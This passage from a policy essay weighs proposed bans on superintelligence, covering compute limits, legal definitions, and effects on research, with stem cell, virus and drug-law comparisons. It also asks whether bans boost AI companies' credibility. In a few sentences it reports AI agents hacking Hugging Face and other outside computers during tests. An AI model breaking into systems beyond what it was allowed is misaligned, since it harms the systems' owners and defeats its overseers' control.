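Some stop advocates would rather limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can calculate this number before training, and a regulator can apply the limit without defining intelligence.

The pause in the American bill covers systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much looser limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or running one at more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

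Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed a much stricter ban. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training a model using more than 10^24 FLOP, or further training an existing model using more than 10^23. Governments would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

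The table compares these limits with some well-known models. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, because companies rarely publish their own.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or proposed limit |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| **10^24** | **MIRI draft treaty: ban above this** |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| **10^25** | **American bill: pause from here up** |
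| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) |
| **10^27** | **Aguirre: ban above this** |

The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. At that price per operation, a developer would reach MIRI's limit after spending about $1.7 million, the American bill's after $17 million and Aguirre's after $1.7 billion. Aguirre's limit would therefore constrain only a handful of very rich companies, while MIRI's would also constrain many start-ups and some universities.

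MIRI's limit would also apply to models that nobody expects to escape human control. ESM3, a protein-design model, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train in 2024. Under the draft treaty, its developers would have needed permission. They might have got it, because the treaty allows exceptions in fields such as medical technology.

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, no known model had reached his limit, so a ban at that level would have had no immediate effect. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that rate has held since Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 already exceed his limit.

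A computing limit meant to keep out the systems that stop advocates fear would have to get stricter over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit of 10^27 operations would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^25 after four years to keep out the same systems. A skeptic who agreed to the original limit might not have agreed to one that low.

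Compute limits have one clear advantage for a skeptic. The firm in Leeds could train its agent with far less than 10^23 FLOP, so even MIRI's training limits would not affect the firm. For the same reason, these limits would do little about small, dangerous hacking agents, which is why ControlAI's draft also restricts skills.

### Whether a law needs a definition

The two bills support Jerry Kaplan's complaint in *Persuasion* that no test identifies research on superintelligence. Both define precursors by their connection with superintelligence, but they provide lists rather than a method for determining whether that connection exists.

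Kaplan adds that data centres have many uses, so inspecting them would not help either. A compute limit avoids both problems because it treats a chatbot, a protein model and an attempt at superintelligence alike. This makes it easier to enforce than Kaplan suggests, but his worry about indiscriminate restrictions still applies.

Dean Ball raised a different objection in his debate with Max Tegmark, arguing that any statute defining superintelligence would also catch systems that people want. This is a good objection to the American definition, because a machine that beats people in most domains could be the one Ball hopes will do mathematics and cure diseases. It is a weaker objection to section 3 of the British draft, because that section describes a danger rather than general ability, and few people want a machine that can defeat the army.

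ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* has another definition of this kind, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, so the definition doesn't cover most useful products.

Nobody can safely check whether a system meets a definition of superintelligence based on its dangers. A company cannot, for example, test whether a model could overthrow the government by letting it try. Regulators would instead have to look for warning signs, such as skill at hacking or making money, which are skills that people want. Ball's objection therefore applies to rules based on these warning signs, even where it fails against the definition.

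Tegmark answered that his drug-style approval scheme needs no definition of superintelligence. He is right that drug law can prevent a disaster without defining it in advance. In the early 1960s, American regulators kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the market without any rule that described it. But drug law does define a drug, mainly by the seller's intended use. A law on powerful AI would also have to establish which products need approval, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The American bill uses a computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead.

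Drug companies can also run trials, in which they give the medicine to some patients and not to others and count who gets better and who gets ill. There is no comparable trial for whether a model would escape human control. Approval might be quick if the experts agree with the skeptic that such an escape is impossible. Otherwise, the company has to prove that its product lacks an ability nobody has ever observed.

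Whether Tegmark's licensing proposal would reduce the burden of a ban depends on what it replaces. The security firm would be better off than under ControlAI's draft, because it could apply for permission that the draft doesn't offer. Developers of ordinary large models would be worse off than under a ban on AGI alone, because all of them would have to prove their products safe, not just the few who came close to building AGI. Licensing would probably burden a skeptic less than the bills legislators have introduced, but the burden would still be substantial.

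Requiring approval before *release* would also give stop advocates less than they want, because AI systems can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during a test. Roll Call reports that the American bill would make companies submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. This would address the earlier risk but create more work for every applicant.

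### When the ban would end

The American bill's pause could end even if superintelligence is impossible. Stan reports that the pause would lift once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department. Congress could prolong the pause, however, by refusing to fund the staff.

The proposed American ban would be permanent, and ControlAI's draft has no expiry date. The Future of Life Institute's statement includes conditions for lifting its prohibition, but even a scientific consensus that superintelligence was impossible would not meet them.

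A legislature can repeal any law, so "permanent" means only that the law has no provision for ending it. But it is hard to think of an event that would persuade a ban's supporters to repeal it. They would take thirty years without superintelligence as proof that the ban had worked, even though skeptics would take it as proof that the ban had been pointless.

When researchers came close to the 14-day limit on embryo research in 2016, scientists and ethicists began to debate whether it was still in the right place. In 2021, the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket objection to going further. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody will come that close to the limit set by a ban on it. The argument for reconsidering the ban may then never arise, while chip suppliers go on filing their returns.

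## Effects on useful research and products

A ban might do more harm by preventing useful work than through the nuisance of filing returns. It could forbid such work outright, as ControlAI's draft would forbid the security firm in Leeds to train its agent. It could deter people from lawful work because they cannot tell what the law allows. It could also drive away investors, who expect less from a restricted field, and researchers, who prefer a field where they can publish.

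A ban could reduce useful research and products even if AGI is impossible. In that case, a ban on AGI alone would prohibit no real work, but rules on precursors and limits on compute would. People also avoid lawful work when their lawyers fear what a prosecutor might argue, and a lawyer can advise caution without believing in AGI. Some investors fund AI research because they hope to own a share of AGI, and a ban would end that hope whether or not it was reasonable. A skeptic might welcome the loss of this investment and regret only the loss of the research's useful by-products.

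### Research on algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. On the book's website, they point to a 2017 paper that made it practical to train useful language models on commercial chips. They argue that a few more breakthroughs like that might let people train dangerous systems on home computers, so that inspecting data centres would achieve little. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but they expect a ban on publishing to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

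MIRI's draft treaty would restrict such research too. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require permission for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted it, cite an estimate, close to Epoch AI's, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

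Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, introduced in the 2017 paper, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues also worry that methods unlike today's might need far less computing. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about this one. But they think limiting computing power while algorithms improve would only delay superintelligence.

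They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, though they concede that the rules may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". But their argument is about efficiency, which engineers also want for ordinary reasons. It saves electricity and lets a small company train a model it could not otherwise afford. Better network designs and better ways of adjusting a model during training and choosing its data reduce the computing needed for medical models as well as chatbots.

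Under the treaty, inspectors would check that anyone training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. A hospital group might get permission to train such a model on its scans. If one of its programmers found a faster way to train it, the inspectors would treat the new method as evidence of forbidden research.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper, illustrates how hard it would be to exempt harmless work. Researchers mainly at Google wrote it to improve machine translation, and they tested the transformer on translating English into German and French. A regulator who exempted translation would have allowed the paper, while one who blocked it would also have held back AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding program that DeepMind built partly on the same mechanism. Max Tegmark is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

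To a skeptic, cheaper training is simply a benefit. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for four years, a model that costs a university $1 million to train today would cost about $12,000, even if chips got no cheaper. A successful ban on algorithm research would prevent most of that saving.

### Stem cells

No government has banned AGI, so the best evidence on lost research comes from other sciences. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory). Scientists could still develop new lines with private or state money. Many wanted to, because mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing ones.

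Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They compared embryonic stem cell research with a field that Bush's policy didn't affect, because a change in the number of American papers after the decision could also have come from the field's growth everywhere or from other countries catching up in science generally. The other field was RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, and American scientists had pioneered both in 1998. The economists chose 16 important papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often American and foreign scientists later cited each group. They reasoned that, without the policy, the American share of citations should have changed by about the same amount in both fields.

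Instead, it fell much further in stem cells. In 2002 and 2003, American work that built on the stem cell papers was 59% below the level the comparison implied. The gap averaged 29% over the next four years, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded. Few universities could do that. Americans who published with foreign colleagues were also mostly unaffected.

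The gap was already 51% in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists. If so, scientists avoided the work before anyone had restricted it, and even a bill that never passes might have a similar effect.

The estimated loss depends on which field the economists compare against. When they used research on animal and adult stem cells instead of RNA interference, they found a drop only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this result less, because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily have moved into animal or adult stem cell research.

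An AI ban would probably be harder to get round than Bush's policy was. Bush withheld only public money, so scientists found other funding. Private investors already pay for most of the leading AI models, and the American and British bills would forbid the work itself, whoever paid for it. Working with foreign colleagues would not help under MIRI's treaty either, because it is meant to apply worldwide. The recovery by 2007 is therefore a poor guide to the effects of an AI ban, and the early losses may be a better one. Bush's policy was also much clearer than either AI bill, because any laboratory could find out whether a cell line had existed in August 2001.

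### Dangerous viruses

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus or microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

In 2014, the U.S. government paused funding for gain-of-function virus research. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), counted 18 projects that might be affected and allowed 12 months for a review. The pause lasted more than three years. The final number of projects was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten of them received exceptions, five for flu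 and five for MERS (TheBlaze, 2017). Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

Twenty-one projects is a small number. The pause policy listed three kinds of virus and the results it was meant to prevent, and funding agencies decided unclear cases one at a time. The agencies could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* stresses the word "urgently" because research that was only necessary did not qualify.

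In May 2025 President Trump issued an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" with a much broader definition that included making a microbe resistant to useful treatments or helping it evade detection. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 research awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and one of its officials had flagged 172 more for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group (2025). The group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, argues that most of the suspended studies used common methods to understand resistance that already exists. In some, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium.

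NIH says in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* that its staff listed the projects that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged safe. Its deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH (2025) also told scientists to check all their projects against the definition by 30 June and said it would not consider exceptions.

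These episodes suggest that the harm to useful research depends heavily on how the restricted work is defined and who applies the definition. Both AI bills resemble the 2025 order more than the 2014 pause, because they list abilities found in much ordinary work. A drafter who wanted to spare that work could follow the 2014 pause by listing a few specific experiments and appointing someone to rule on doubtful cases. The comparison is limited because both restrictions applied to public funding, and a count of suspended projects doesn't show what the scientists would have discovered.

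### Illegal drugs

Drug laws are a closer parallel to the AI bills because they apply to private research too. Many governments put LSD, cannabis and MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I, the strictest category, and scientists need a special licence to study them.

*Illegal Drugs Laws* (Nutt 2015) describes the British version. Nutt is a neuroscientist whose own studies suffered under the rules, so he is not neutral, but his complaints are specific. A licence took about a year to get and cost about £5,000. Only four British hospitals had one, although every hospital could keep heroin, which is in a less strict category. Nutt estimates that the rules made his research about ten times as expensive. His team needed a licence for placebo cannabis, and was on its third import licence because each one expired after eight weeks.

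Nutt was also developing chemical relatives of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements that can come with Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar compounds as party drugs, and Britain banned the whole family, including the ones Nutt was testing. The work stopped because some of the laboratories could not afford licences. The firm in Leeds would have a similar problem under ControlAI's draft, which defines a dangerous skill broadly enough to cover its medical and commercial uses.

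Publication counts are less clear. *Trends in the top cited articles on classic psychedelics* counts 8,889 papers on drugs such as LSD. The yearly number peaked around 1965 to 1975, declined over roughly 25 years of strict control and began to rise again around 2010. Other things also hurt the field, including that LSD's main manufacturer stopped supplying it in 1965. But cannabis research has grown since the 1960s under the same strict controls, according to *A bibliometric analysis of the cannabis and cannabinoid research literature*, so a severe law can make research slow and expensive without stopping a field from growing.

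Lawmakers can also be slow to repair the damage. In July 2025 the United States passed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which included new registration rules for research on Schedule I drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. A year later scientists still could not use most of the reforms because the government had not published the detailed rules, according to *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act Scientists Are Still Waiting* by SSDP, a student group that campaigns against the war on drugs.

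One of Nutt's objections to drug law is that it ignores quantity, so that a single molecule of a banned drug is illegal. The same objection applies to the lists of forbidden abilities in the two bills, which would restrict even small projects, but not to compute limits, which depend entirely on quantity and would leave small projects alone.

### A machine that solves mathematics

In his November 2025 debate with Tegmark, Dean Ball gave the kind of system he expects by about 2030 as an example of what a ban might prevent. He imagined that it would have solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, made a century's progress in some sciences within five or ten years, and begun to speed up AI research, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared.

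AI began producing such mathematics sooner than that. In October 2026 OpenAI used AI to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The proof passed a computer check, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a refutation by its own model in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In November OpenAI released an AI proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size, which Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional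 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Mathematics is far from finished, but the mathematical part of Ball's example no longer seems far-fetched.

It is harder to say whether he was right about the danger. None of these systems tried to take over the world, but other models from the same companies broke into outside computers during tests that year. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are written in a kind of programming language, and a model that is good at programming is often good at finding security flaws. So it may be difficult to ban models that can break into computers while keeping those that can write such proofs.

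Some of the proposed bans would not have prevented these proofs. The Future of Life Institute's statement covers only systems that beat people at essentially everything, and the systems that produced the proofs still do badly at much open-ended work. Tegmark's licensing scheme might not have prevented the proofs either, because it would require approval before release, and several of them came from models that the companies were using internally.

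The American bill would almost certainly have prevented the proofs if it had been in force when the companies trained the models, because its pause covers models much smaller than today's leading ones. MIRI's lower limit would have had the same effect. But if MIRI's treaty had taken effect only after that training, the companies could have kept using the models, and some of the proofs might have appeared anyway. The effect of Aguirre's limit is less clear, because the companies have not said how much computing power the models used.

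ControlAI's draft would not have applied to work done wholly in America. A British company that trained a similar model could have committed a crime by improving the model's hacking skills, regardless of what theorems the model proved. Ball's hypothetical machine does AI research, which both bills restrict, so both would probably forbid it even if everyone agreed it was harmless.

A skeptic can value these results without thinking that they lead to AGI. But few of them have an obvious practical use yet, and mathematicians might eventually have found some of the proofs themselves. The loss would be much greater if similar systems could make comparable progress in medicine. That will be harder because new treatments have to be tested in clinical trials, while a proof can be checked by computer.

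Ball also argued that researchers cannot find out whether a powerful system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Some of the research that a ban would prevent could help companies stop today's agents from hacking other people's computers, so losing it could matter even to skeptics who might see no need for research on controlling AGI.

### Specialised tools and general models

Advocates of a ban reply that people could keep most of what they value. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a ban need not take away today's chatbots or self-driving cars, though ChatGPT would change less often. They would allow new medical AI as long as it had proper oversight and did not become dangerously general. They admit that people would miss out on better general models but think the public is "mostly not clamoring" for those.

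Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the American drug regulator kills far more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. This is awkward for Tegmark, who wants to regulate AI in much the same way. It also gives skeptics an argument against a ban on AI, which could likewise cause deaths that nobody notices by delaying cures. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that superintelligence would kill everyone, which would outweigh any number of delayed cures. But a skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible would expect the ban to delay cures without preventing that catastrophe.

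*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow more. Aguirre worries about systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. A general chatbot that needs constant supervision would qualify. That described most popular AI products when the essay was published in March 2025. It fits the agents of late 2026 less well, because they can work alone for the equivalent of a day on many kinds of task.

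The advocates' best examples of useful AI that a ban would spare are in science and medicine. AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind trained it with about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so even MIRI's proposed treaty would not have required permission. By mid-2025 the American drug regulator had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Most of them help doctors read scans, for instance to find strokes, which does not require general-purpose AI.

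General models dominate products that work with language or computer code. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI, and programmers mostly use general models that have had some extra training in programming. Mathematics has also shifted towards general models. In 2024 DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. A year later general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of six.

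Many specialised tools also depend on general ones. DeepMind used its general model Gemini to prepare training problems for one of its Olympiad systems, and researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, built an experimental driving model on Gemini in 2024. A ban that preserved today's general models would let engineers keep building on them, but their tools would no longer benefit from better general models. The advocates are therefore right that a ban could spare many useful products, but their argument is more persuasive for existing products than for future ones.

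They also hope that money would move from general AI to specialised tools. Aguirre would encourage this by making developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm and protecting the makers of safer ones from that liability. Something similar happened on a small scale during the virus pause. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes two flu projects whose scientists kept their grants but had to spend the money on other research. They weren't allowed to spend it on the original experiments until 2019.

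A government agency wanted to keep paying those scientists to study flu. Investors in AI have no such commitment to medicine or science. If a ban ended their hopes of owning AGI, some might fund better stroke detectors, and others might buy property. A skeptic who thinks the money is being wasted now could be content with either, but only spending on the stroke detectors would make up for lost research.

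## Whether a ban lends credibility to the companies' claims

Some skeptics worry more that a ban would attract investors to AI companies than that it would drive them away. They expect that if a legislature bans superintelligence, the public and investors will infer that it must be near, since governments rarely forbid what nobody can do. The companies that claim to be building it would then gain money, status and influence over the rules.

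All of this could happen even if AGI is impossible, because each step depends only on what people believe about it.

### Hype and its critics

This argument draws on writers who were mostly criticizing talk of AGI in general, not bans on it. Hanna and Bender call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They think people who accept those claims come to treat building AGI, or guarding against it, as more urgent than anything else a society might do. They cite former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, who said AI's carbon emissions should not worry us because AGI will solve climate change.

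Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI helped win support for Stargate, a huge data-centre project announced at the White House in January 2025, and for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask anyone who talks about "the promise or threat of AGI" which social problems they want to hide. That advice applies to advocates of a ban as well as to company bosses.

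O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in the essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires a great deal of capital and very little regulation. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can also ask investors to overlook its lack of profit. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

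Critics can help such companies without meaning to. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product but responds with dread instead of hope. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the inflated claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. Critics who warn the public about this power make the claim more believable to investors. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to predictions of human extinction. On this view, a law that punished the development of superintelligence with prison would also be criti-hype, because it would accept the companies' exaggerated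 claims about what they can build.

### Whether people would take a ban as evidence

A ban is good evidence that superintelligence is near only if legislators are much more likely to pass one when it is near than when it isn't. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and that Congress would be twice as likely to ban it if it were that close as if it weren't. If Congress then passes a ban, the investor's odds should double from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If Congress would be only 1.1 times as likely to pass the ban, the probability should rise to 22%.

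The smaller increase seems more realistic, because legislators get much of their information about superintelligence from the companies. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that a senior figure at Meta warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, and that a congresswoman then asked how many more of the companies' engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress regulated the industry. An investor who had already read the warning would learn little from a law based on it.

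Many people will not reason so carefully, and may take a law as an official finding that the danger is real. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of survey respondents that a ban had passed, then asking everyone how soon they expected superintelligence. Neither O'Sullivan nor Hanna and Bender measure this effect. They observe that executives talk about AGI and that investors fund the companies, but some of those investors may be investing because of products that already sell.

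It is easier to measure how widely a warning about AI spreads than how many people believe it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune two days later that the post had more than 150 million views. But that count includes people who scrolled past the post or laughed at it, and it doesn't measure whether anyone bought shares because of it.

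The timing suggests that calls for a ban have not mattered much to investors so far. Investors already believed OpenAI's promises enough to value it at $500 billion at the start of October 2025, weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its statement and almost a year before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. A ban might still persuade more cautious investors, such as pension fund managers.

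### The "Super Intelligence" order

Governments can also lend the companies credibility without banning anything. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order followed a White House summit where technology executives signed a separate accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

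Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". So a president who opposes a ban gave the companies the endorsement that skeptics fear a ban would give them.

Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. A court applying Sanders and Casar's bill would use the definition in the bill. Few voters read definitions, though, and now that the government calls AI "super intelligence", a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

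Renaming AI "superintelligence" may also make the new word less impressive through overuse. Hanna and Bender think that "AI" inspired awe until marketers overused it, and that "AGI" now inspires that awe instead. In early December Trump called "super intelligence" a much more accurate term, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still saying AI. If officials end up using the new word for ordinary software, such as programs that sort their email, it will impress investors less.

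The order's effects on public belief and share prices are hard to isolate because Trump signed it six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill and three weeks after Coxon's post.

### What a ban would do to the promise

Even if a ban made investors more confident that AGI was coming, it would also make it illegal for companies to sell it. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10% chance of building AGI, which would then be worth $5 trillion. Ignoring the wait, that chance is worth $500 billion today. A ban then persuades the investor that the chance is 20%, but the investor also thinks there is only a 25% chance that the company could keep and sell the system. The expected value is now 0.20 × 0.25 × $5 trillion, or $250 billion, half what it was before. With those odds of keeping and selling the system, the ban would have to more than quadruple the investor's estimate that the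 company will build AGI, to over 40%, before the company gained any value.

Several companies and their leaders have behaved as if strict laws would hurt them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that was far milder than a ban and would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Greg Brockman, who said that Astra might qualify as AGI, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI laws, which suggests that he does not expect a ban to enrich OpenAI.

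PauseAI argues more generally that companies attract customers and investors by playing down the dangers of their products. It says that scientists and campaigners had been warning about extinction since the early 2000s, and that the companies hardly mentioned it until 2023. That May, when senators asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about his old blog post on extinction, he talked about jobs instead.

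That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but it describes their behaviour in 2023. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). Samrat X and Sharma suspect that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone anyway, and they rightly point out that both could be true.

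A slowdown would also be much easier on the companies than a ban. They could keep promising AGI, and the rules might hold back their rivals. Amodei has since proposed legislation, but safety experts warn that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic has also written its own proposal for a law on testing advanced models and intends to back it with substantial funds. Skeptics therefore have some reason to fear that the companies will shape the rules, but the companies are trying to shape rules they could accept, rather than a ban.

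Licences may do more than bans for a company's reputation, because a licence singles out the company that holds it. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver, as alchemists hoped to do. The ban applied to all alchemists, so it didn't make any one of them look more credible than the others. But in the 1440s and 1450s Henry VI licensed several alchemists to try making gold, and they could show their royal licences to backers. The American bill would require AI companies to obtain charters once its pause ended, and a company might similarly show its charter to investors.

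A bill that never passes could also help the companies more than a law would, because it publicizes their technology as terribly powerful without taking away their right to sell it. Investors would become slightly more confident in AGI, and their chance of profiting from it would hardly change. Both current bills seem likely to fail.

### What Newport wants

Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but still wants the government to act against the companies pursuing it. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he complains that these companies solemnly describe the harms their models will cause while acting as if they could do nothing about them.

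Newport's demands became more specific after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newport replied in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the real trouble comes from one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools, a language model with its safety restrictions removed, few or no limits on its actions, and up to several days to work unsupervised.

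Newport wants the companies to stop making these agents more powerful. He called a proposed consumer boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic a good start and suggested that Congress might act next. He thinks the companies could drop this work with almost no loss of revenue. That is plausible for experiments with hacking tools, but less so for long unsupervised runs, since the ability to work alone for hours is one of the main attractions of today's agents. The companies could also argue that somebody has to find out what a model can do without its restrictions before a criminal removes them.

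In the next day's essay, Newport insisted that intervention need not mean giving up AI research. He pointed out that systems which study proteins or drive cars have little to do with large language models, so Congress could restrain OpenAI and Anthropic without holding those systems back. (He makes the division sound neater than it is, because engineers now build some specialised tools on top of general models.)

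*It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (Newport, 2026) calls on Congress to question OpenAI and Anthropic in public about what they are building and why. Newport wants members to identify the particular systems that cause problems instead of discussing "AI" in general. He also wants them to ask why OpenAI did not stop its experiments after the first unauthorised attack, whether the company should face criminal charges, and whether the companies' leaders accept harm to other people because they believe they are in a race to save humanity.

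Congress could do all of this without taking a view on whether superintelligence is possible. It might still flatter the companies, as it sometimes does in hearings. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman talked about jobs, a senator asked whether he would be qualified to administer new AI rules himself, and Altman said he loved his current job.

A law resulting from the inquiry could require containment and supervision for agents with hacking tools. The security firm in Leeds would probably already comply, at least on containment, since its agent breaks only into copies of its clients' systems. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, would make it a crime to train that agent.

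O'Sullivan, too, suggests that governments could make developers show that their systems are safe before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous areas of AI research. He adds that the case for these measures does not depend on whether AGI ever arrives. So two harsh critics of superintelligence talk think people can support restricting a technology without believing what its sellers say about it.

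Legislators can forbid people from attempting something without implying that the attempt could succeed. The 1735 Witchcraft Act, for example, punished people for pretending to have magical powers. A ban on superintelligence could include a sentence saying that legislators take no position on whether anyone can build it. Advocates of a ban might not like that sentence, because their main reason for wanting one is the danger of superintelligence.

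### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits included the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head had thought Sanders and Casar's bill was not measured enough. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that developing AGI or superintelligence is already illegal in California (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). No court had ruled on that claim when they filed the suit.

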